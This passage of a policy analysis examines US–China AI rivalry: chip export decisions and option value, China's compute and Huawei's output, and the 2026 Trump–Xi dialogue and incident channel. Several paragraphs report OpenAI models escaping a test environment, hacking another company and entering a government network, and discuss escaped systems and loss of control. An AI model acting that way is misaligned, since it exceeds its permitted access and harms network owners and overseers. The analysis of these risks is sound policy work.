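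| Right to depart after consultation | The escalator clause | The limit stays |
| Case-by-case judgment | The blacklisting of Megaspeed | Sales stay legal |

A compelled review would suit many AI decisions, because it sets a deadline but leaves the choice to officials. For example, if government testers found that a Chinese model could complete a long cyberattack without human help, the responsible departments would have to meet within seven days and send Congress a written decision within 30. They could choose to do nothing, but they would have to give reasons. If they missed the deadline, modest measures would start automatically, such as warnings to power companies and hospitals. Sabotage and military strikes should never start automatically, because a missed deadline does not justify an irreversible action.

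Two new American bodies could run such reviews. One is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in the defence authorization act for 2026. The committee must study the path toward AGI, including rivals' progress, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control advanced systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. Its members are senior, but it has no authority over export controls and is due to close at the end of 2027.

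The other body is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also oversees the agencies most likely to detect a hidden Chinese project, so warnings could reach the president sooner. But because a president created the task force, a president can also ignore or dissolve it. And a body that both judges the evidence and recommends the response may let one task influence the other.

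Congress could separate those jobs by having the task force certify that the evidence meets a written standard and requiring the department with the power to act to respond by a deadline. Under a 30-day rule, the Commerce Department could have had to respond in July 2025 to the June inspection of Megaspeed. The department could still have put the trade truce first, but it would have had to tell Congress so 16 months before it blacklisted the company.

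## Nvidia chip sales to China and decisions that cannot be reversed

A deadline can force officials to decide, but some decisions are hard to correct afterwards. Washington can revoke an export licence in a day, but it can't recall a chip that has arrived in China or a model that a Chinese company has trained on it. Although that seems a good reason to refuse sales, refusing may be irreversible too. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia may switch to Huawei's chips, and a later offer to sell might not bring them back.

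### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision until more information arrives. Suppose selling a batch of chips now would gain the United States 10 units of value, in revenue and influence over Chinese developers, but carries a 30% chance of a later loss of 25 units, perhaps because the chips help China's armed forces. The expected value of selling now is 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 units.

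Officials could instead wait a year, learn whether the chips would do that harm, and sell only if they would not. Some customers will have gone elsewhere by then, so the gain falls to 6. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is more than selling now is worth, even though selling now looked worthwhile. But suppose the year of refusal also strengthens China's chip industry, and that this is a loss of 2 to the United States whatever officials learn. Waiting is then worth only 2.2, which is less than selling now is worth.

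| Case | Sell now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The year reveals the truth | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| It also strengthens the rival's industry, at a cost of 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| The same, but the chance of harm is 35% | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| No gain to the rival, but only an even chance of learning the truth | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In the last row, officials who learn nothing would not sell at all, because the expected loss of 7.5 exceeds the gain of 6. A government that waits without a signpost to watch therefore accepts the drawbacks of delay to keep open an option it may never be able to use.

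Both camps can appeal to option value in good faith, because each believes the other's policy would do something that cannot be undone. They disagree about how much a refusal to sell helps Chinese chipmakers, and small changes in that estimate change which policy is better. One compromise is to sell a third of the chips now and decide on the rest in a year. If that third were enough to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, so that Chinese chipmakers gained nothing, the compromise would be worth about 3.6, which is more than the second row gives for either selling or withholding everything. If Chinese chipmakers grew anyway, the compromise would be no better than selling everything at once.

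### How many chips reached China

Most of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally were H20s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before the US government stopped sales in April 2025. Those sales cannot be reversed, and how much computing capacity they gave China depends on the measure. The chips equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but nearly 1.8 million, about eight times as many, in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models.

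ChinaTalk also estimated all the computing power that Chinese companies could use, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
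| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal sales supplied about a sixth of the total. A second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, was almost the same. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the figure for rented chips is largely guesswork.

The H200 could have changed these proportions. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, but far fewer arrived. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to October 25, which would cover about 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each.

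Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. China's planning agency had to approve every purchase, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. In July, officials reportedly said companies could buy a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives these details and reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November.

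The purchase limits match the strengths of Chinese chips, which compete with Nvidia's for running models but fall short for training, as Tom's Hardware notes. Beijing was in effect making the compromise as a buyer, importing what Chinese chipmakers could not supply and reserving the rest of the market for them. Chinese companies paid higher prices as a result. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

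The chips in Hong Kong show that a sale becomes irreversible in stages. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales. While Nvidia owns them, it can offer them to other customers. Once Chinese companies own them, Beijing can decide when to bring them to the mainland, and Washington is unlikely to get them back. The chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

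Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping H200s may not end its Chinese business. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing allows them in, China will stay more dependent on American chips than its limits on the H200 suggest.

### What Huawei can make

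Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs only about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

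Huawei's output of AI chips is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, not of processors. SMIC, its main foundry, should be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that a third of that capacity could yield millions of Ascend processors. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US export controls of December 2024 took effect, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips projected for that year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half would use slower memory, which is better suited to processing a model's prompt than to generating its answer.

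Even 240,000 may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

Even with more memory, Huawei would be limited by the chips SMIC can make. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last until at least 2030. If Huawei relies on Chinese memory suppliers, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from about threefold to ninefold. The chips Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2028 would still provide only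 about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but four to six times all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China can use now. The first comparison may reassure officials who care mainly about the American lead, but the second matters more to anyone worried about what a Chinese AI system could do, however good American systems are.

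The memory shortage weakens Huang's argument in the short run. If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, extra customers will raise its prices and profits without raising its output. The profits could still pay for expansion later, and customers also help in a way that money can't, by revealing faults in Huawei's software for its engineers to fix. This happens even when a project fails, as when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers and had to go back to Nvidia. Nvidia improved its own software by working with leading AI companies in this way, and export controls push Chinese developers to do the same work for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this process can lead to better chips but has barely begun, because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

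### Had Beijing already decided?

The cost of 2 in the example counts against American policy only if China's chip industry would otherwise have grown more slowly. The Chinese state had committed to building a domestic chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan aimed for China to produce 70% of its core components and materials within ten years. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. American restrictions on Huawei from 2019 added urgency to this existing effort.

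Chinese companies had made no such commitment. Before the controls, they bought mostly from Nvidia because its chips were better than Chinese ones. The controls gave them a commercial reason to want domestic chips, as the state already did, and the sudden ban on the H20 in 2025 gave them another.

By 2026, Beijing was limiting Nvidia's sales more tightly than Washington was. In August, the market research firm TrendForce expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). Chan put Chinese suppliers' 2025 share at 41%, though that figure may cover a broader market. American refusals to allow sales can't explain the whole increase, since Washington was approving H200 sales at the time. Lutnick may have hurt the case for sales by saying publicly that they would keep China dependent, which gave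 Beijing a strong reason to limit purchases.

The evidence favours those who wanted to refuse H200 sales. A refusal would have added little to a policy that Beijing was already enforcing, while a million H200s would have given China a great deal of computing power. The amount is disputed. IFP put it at about four times what China could manufacture in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei implies that it would slightly exceed that company's output alone. The case for selling was stronger in 2022, when Chinese companies still bought whatever worked best, but Washington can't restore that market by issuing licences now.

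Selling chips is also less permanent than it looks, because newer chips soon outperform them. If the speed of the best chip doubles every two years, a chip delivered today will be a quarter as fast as the best one in four years. The lasting effects of a sale come from what the buyer does with the chip while it is still competitive, such as training a model or learning a method.

### A program that outlives its reason

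In November 2024 the US–China Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race for AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The proposal assumes that the first country to reach AGI gains an advantage large enough to justify a crash program, and that the United States might not get there first without one.

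The original Manhattan Project is a warning about such assumptions, because it continued after the fear that had justified it proved unfounded. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States used the weapon against Japan the following August, and by then the project had a workforce, a budget of about $2 billion and new reasons to continue.

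Canceling an AGI program's contracts would not undo China's response to the program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected in 2025 that the proposal assumes rivals will accept a lasting imbalance instead of acting to prevent it. Congress could reduce the danger by funding the program in stages, starting with power supplies and protection against theft, which would be useful in most scenarios. Merging the leading companies' research would be much harder to undo, so Congress could require a separate vote on it, with a new assessment of whether China was racing.

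### Buildings and interests

Data centres abroad create a different commitment. Chips rented outside China are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, and projects in Southeast Asia account for the biggest share of them. Once an American company has built a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government controls the land, the electricity and the police. Washington can still withhold new chips and parts, and the threat of future restrictions in the November 2026 rule relies on this. That pressure works slowly, because an operator can run the chips it already has for years. If Washington pressed too hard, the host could turn to Chinese suppliers, at least for running models.

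People and organizations come to depend on a policy too. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that fear of an arms race with China has helped create one. It traces the chip controls to AI safety researchers who saw computing power as the easiest input to govern, and says that former staff of Georgetown's CSET carried the idea into the Biden administration. Anthropic and OpenAI then began to advocate keeping ahead of China. The essay puts the controls' cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and says policymakers consulted too few experts on China or the industry before imposing them.

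This account explains why a policy might continue after its assumptions fail. Huawei has a $12 billion business that benefits from Nvidia's absence, and the US government takes a quarter of the revenue from licensed H200s. If a signpost showed that either country's policy was failing, some of the people best placed to notice would lose money by saying so. The account leaves out the interests on the other side, such as Nvidia's, and it doesn't refute the case for controls, since people with something to gain can still be right.

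### China's own export controls

China proposed similar export controls of its own on October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreign users through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

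The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which is realistic because Beijing could not recall models such as DeepSeek's R1. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, so Beijing could keep the current openness or end it model by model.

Beijing could easily repeal these controls, but it might not be able to reverse their effects. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models would wonder whether the next version would be available, much as Chinese companies came to wonder about Nvidia's chips. The controls could also deprive American analysts of some of their best evidence. Analysts can download an open model and examine it for as long as they like. If a model is available only through a website, they can see only its answers, and its developer can change it or cut off their access.

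### Riding out the race

In RAND's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race to build AGI first, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They want Washington to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI might quickly give an adversary. The strategy does not restrict the pace of American research. It aims to leave American leaders with as many long-term options as possible, however the technology develops.

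Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines and hardened silos. These made a surprise attack far less attractive because the victim could still retaliate. A country able to withstand an AI-enabled attack would likewise have less reason to panic if its rival moved a few months ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a more competitive case for prioritizing resilience, arguing that even modest advantages in it could compound into a decisive edge.

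Resilience would also reduce the loss if selling chips proved to be a mistake, although delivered chips still could not be recalled. If better defences cut the possible loss in the example from 25 to 15, selling now would be worth 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5. This is more than the 4.2 from waiting, even if refusing sales did not help China's chip industry.

Those who want to race reply that some options are available only for a limited time. If automated research lets the leader get too far ahead to catch, a country that spent its money on protecting power grids could lose its lead for good. The Rideout strategy does not call for developers to slow down, which weakens this objection, but money and officials' attention are still limited.

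The disagreement depends on how likely an advantage is to last. Suppose spending a given sum on resilience would cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points, while spending it on racing would raise the chance of reaching AGI first by 20 points. If losing a lasting advantage would be as bad as the disaster, racing is the better use of the money only if the advantage has more than a 25% chance of lasting. If racing also adds three points to the risk of disaster, that threshold rises to 40%. DeepSeek's reproduction of o1's main advance within months suggests that an advantage would be short, while METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic suggests the opposite, but both pieces of evidence predate AGI.

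A government that puts the chance well below the threshold should prefer resilience, which it can start building on its own. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would add mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war, but both need China's agreement.

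## The 2026 Trump–Xi AI agreements and what could trigger cooperation

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in 2024. In 2026 their leaders agreed to resume the talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has said publicly which incidents count as serious, so in adaptive planning terms the warning is a prepared action without a defined trigger.

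### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments recognized the need for formal talks in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) judge the results modest. The most significant came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

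Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Relations were already tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on September 20, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Their talks included the first AI dialogue under Trump. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)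 reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

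Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

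It is unclear whether the channel works yet or whether the November dialogue took place. As of November 17, the governments had not said when the dialogue would be held, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count that meeting as the November round. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel, and reports only that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

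### Where the two accounts differ

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, whose wording is almost identical. The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen differ much more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
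| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Humans must be involved | No mention |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's government kept writing "AI". In November, Xinhua's full Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. The difference hardly matters while American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent.

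The difference over military AI is more serious. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of the understanding, both from one interview with Bessent. In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picked its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Yang and Wang report Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions. Xi may still have agreed in private, but an American commander who counted on Chinese restraint would be relying on the treasury secretary's television interview. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge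 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The nuclear statement of 2024 is firmer, because scholars in Beijing describe the same commitment that Americans do. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 times since 2019. One of them, Sun Chenghao, calls the 2024 statement a clear red line. Another, Qi Haotian, explains that any promise of human control is hard to define because armed forces are putting AI into many stages of their work, such as sorting intelligence and advising commanders. A human can therefore make the final decision and still depend on software at every earlier step.

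### What moved the two sides

Fear of AI and the need for a trade deal could each explain the 2026 agreements. Their timing helps to separate the two.

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, and by July 21 officials were planning the September talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The most alarming public news came in late July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The disclosure came too late to have caused the decision to talk, but it may have influenced what the two sides discussed. The incident channel appeared in September, after the disclosure and weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the channel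 before the leaders met.

Growing cyber capabilities gave both governments another reason to talk, and the September agenda was to include the risks of increasingly powerful models. They also gave Washington a reason to compete. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

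Trade explains the setting of the talks better than fear does. Diplomats and White House security officials led the American side in Geneva. In 2026 Bessent and He, who also run the trade negotiations, led the AI dialogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced they had held it under the trade consultation mechanism. In the same weeks, the two countries produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to buy American coal. This doesn't prove that AI was a bargaining chip, because the trade teams may simply have been the officials who met most often.

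Another explanation, from Chinese commentators, was that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). This explanation is flattering to China, and the Trump administration's behaviour does little to support it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, and Bessent talks about preserving what he believes is a US lead.

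The trade truce probably made the dialogue possible, and the incidents probably led to the channel. The truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapses and the AI talks continue, shared fear is probably sustaining them. If the talks stop too, the trade explanation will look much stronger. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rule, a small sign that the contacts can continue through a dispute.

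### The hotline and the balloon

A frightening event can push rivals toward cooperation, and the usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war while their letters took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which opened in August. That month they also signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

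The crisis gave new urgency to talks on a test ban, which had begun in 1958 and were stuck on inspections of underground tests. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. They agreed on a ban that left out underground tests, since each country could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory. But both countries went on testing underground for decades, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force after its retreat in Cuba.

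The Chinese balloon of 2023 had the opposite effect. It drifted across the United States for several days. Beijing said it was a weather craft that had blown off course, but Washington called it a spy balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. After an American fighter shot it down on February 4, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, who refused the call. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country. Biden and Xi did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November.

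The Cuban missile crisis and the 2023 balloon incident differed in ways that matter for AI. In 1962 both leaders knew they might die in a war, and they could settle the crisis partly in secret. The balloon threatened almost nobody, but it was visible from the ground and humiliated both governments, so backing down was politically harder than staying angry. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link in 2023, but it didn't help because one minister would not use it.

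An AI channel could fail in the same way, especially if officials first use it during a crisis. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before then. The Cold War hotline's operators sent test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could exchange reports of minor incidents every month, so that a call would not itself look like an emergency or a concession.

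### Accidents and escaped systems

RAND has studied the incentives for US–China conflict, competition and cooperation across the five national security problems that Mitre described, and the incentives differ by problem. Both governments have reason to fear AI systems that act on their own and amateurs with dangerous weapons, but a wonder weapon or a shift in the balance of power could help one country at the other's expense. An event is more likely to bring the two together if it draws attention to the dangers they share, but most of the possible triggers would also draw attention to ways one country could gain over the other.

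A serious accident is the most commonly proposed trigger for cooperation. In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, an accident frightens governments into a treaty, which the United States and China then evade. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants better communication about major incidents because a government may mistake a technical failure for an attack. Such a mistake could follow an incident like the one OpenAI disclosed, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company, while only OpenAI would have had the records showing what its model was doing.

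The case suggests a workable threshold for the channel. Each government could promise to report within 24 hours of learning that an AI system based in its territory had entered a foreign network without permission, whatever the cause. Officials would not have to agree on what "serious" means or wait for proof of harm. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes.

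Even with a clear threshold, countries would have reasons not to report an incident. A report reveals what a system can do and that its developer failed to contain it. Governments could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate hack as an accident. The country receiving the report would want technical evidence, which the reporting country might refuse to share because the evidence would help in a real attack. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, which could at least establish what a normal report looks like.

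A major accident might also increase competition. If one shut down an American laboratory for six months, some Chinese officials would see it as a warning and others as a chance to catch up. An accident that a government managed to hide would not change its rival's views.

An AI system that escaped human control and spread through both countries would give them a stronger reason to cooperate. Each government would see the damage on its own networks, so it would not have to trust the other's account. They could share ways to recognize the system, trace where it came from and shut down infected data centres. Sullivan and Feldman would have the US discuss loss of control with China even in World One, where the two countries are racing toward superintelligence. Sun also lists loss of control among the risks that no country can handle alone.

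But the two governments could lose this chance in the first few days. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants considered hostile action while they still suspected China. Cooperation would also be awkward if one country's laboratory had built the system. The developer would know best how to stop it, but explaining that could reveal how to build it. The other government might also secretly keep a copy of the system.

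### Misuse by a third party

Xiao and Sun both worry that AI could help terrorists or other small groups make biological weapons. Sullivan and Feldman propose cooperation with China against such groups in World Three, where superintelligence is possible and easy to copy.

After an attack, both governments might be able to identify the victims and the weapon, but they could find it much harder to establish which AI model the attackers used. A company that runs its model on its own computers may have a record of the conversations, but nobody has such a record if the attackers downloaded the model. Washington would probably blame Beijing for allowing the release if the model turned out to be an openly released Chinese one, while Beijing could blame American security if it was a stolen American model.

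The two governments have some experience with a similar problem in fentanyl, which criminals make from chemicals that Chinese companies sell. American officials have pressed China for years to control the exports. According to Fortune, the White House welcomed China's decision in September 2026 to add controls on two more of these chemicals, and both sides pointed to recent arrests. Similar cooperation on AI might include checks on orders for synthetic DNA and shared tests for models that could help make a pathogen. Police could also exchange information about suspects.

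Cooperation against a shared danger is one of the easier kinds to start because it does not require agreement about who should lead in AI. Its weakness is that a government can withhold help until it gets something else it wants. This weakness is also evident in the dispute over fentanyl, where Trump has used tariffs to force Chinese action on the drug.

### A military near miss

Qi warns that AI could speed up military decisions so much that an isolated incident grows into a confrontation before commanders can stop it. If an AI-guided Chinese drone turned sharply toward an American ship near Taiwan and the ship's crew held their fire, the Americans would have radar data and video. But only the Chinese could find out whether an officer or the software had ordered the turn, and that might take them days.

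A near miss of this kind could support rules for keeping drones away from crewed ships, or a promise to explain unusual manoeuvres within hours. Both would fit naturally in the memorandum on military crisis communications. A near miss could also strengthen the nuclear principle. Sun proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt that principle and later extending it to other strategic weapons. Experts would break nuclear operations into steps and look for the risks AI creates at each one. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and advises the two countries to build on general principles before attempting substantive military talks.

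This caution is sensible, but it delays the parts of an agreement that would make a difference. A US directive already requires American weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so an understanding that humans should be "involved" may add no new obligation for American forces. Outsiders also can't check whether a Chinese officer has time to reject a computer's advice.

A near miss could also persuade each side to automate faster. If American officers concluded that the crew had survived only because the drone turned away, they might want a defence that reacts faster than a person. China would then have the same reason to speed up its own. Qi describes the danger as winning the race but losing security. If the public saw the video first, the political reaction would be more like the one to the 2023 Chinese balloon than the one to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

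### What verification can and cannot change

Reliable ways to check compliance would be among the most important tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter requested. Sun identifies verification and a lack of trust as obstacles to arms control in general. A breakthrough in verification could itself trigger cooperation, because governments could then accept agreements they now reject as unenforceable.

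An invented example shows how verification would interact with an accident. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gains 4 points. If both race, each gains 1. A country that races while the other holds back gains 6, and the country that holds back loses 5. Let *p* be a country's confidence that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then the better choice only if:

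4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

This would require *p* to be above 1.5, which is impossible, so both countries race however much they trust each other. An accident might convince them that the winner of a race could lose control of its system, which would cut the gain for racing alone from 6 to 2. Verification instead lets the deceived country respond early, which might cut its loss from 5 to 1 and halve the cheater's gain.

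| What has changed | Gain from racing alone | Loss from holding back alone | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | Restraint never pays |
| An accident | 2 | 5 | More than 75% |
| Verification | 3 | 1 | More than 67% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | More than 40% |

With these numbers, either change alone makes restraint possible only between countries that already trust each other a good deal. Both together make it possible even between countries that each think the other will probably cheat, which better describes Washington and Beijing. This is a reason to build verification tools early. Fear after an accident may fade within months, and inspectors need longer than that to develop and test their methods.

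Some terms would be easier for each government to verify than others, since large data centres are much easier to count than a waiting period is to check. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban faced a similar choice and banned only the tests they could detect. An AI equivalent might limit only the largest training clusters. It would have the same gap as the test ban, since developers could shift their work to whatever remained legal. Inspections could also increase rivalry if either side suspected the inspectors of stealing model weights or choosing targets for sabotage.

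### Near parity and visible takeoff

The case for treating near parity, a lead too small to matter, as a trigger for cooperation is that rivals may be readier to negotiate when neither expects to win. The Cold War partly supports this. The first treaty limits on American and Soviet missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. But the hotline and the test ban came in 1963, when the United States had many more nuclear weapons. Near parity may therefore help rivals agree to limit the technology itself, but they can set up crisis communications without it.

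The US and Chinese governments might not notice parity in AI at the same time. If Chinese officials believed DeepSeek's estimate that V4 was two months behind, they would expect to negotiate as equals, while American officials who believed CAISI's estimate of eight months would see no need to make concessions. Testing each other's public models on an agreed set of private tasks could bring the two estimates closer, and would fit Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods.

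Even if the United States and China both recognized that they were at parity, mistrust might prevent an agreement, as it prevents coordination on safety in RAND's Cold War 2 scenario. A close race also makes a short sprint more tempting, because a few months of extra effort could change who is ahead.

Visible takeoff might end this temptation or make it overwhelming. Takeoff is the danger that led Lifland and colleagues to call for an international agreement. The governments could agree to wait before using a new model to help build the next, or to limit the computing power that automated researchers may use. Both would have a strong reason to act if they believed a takeoff was close and nobody could control its results.

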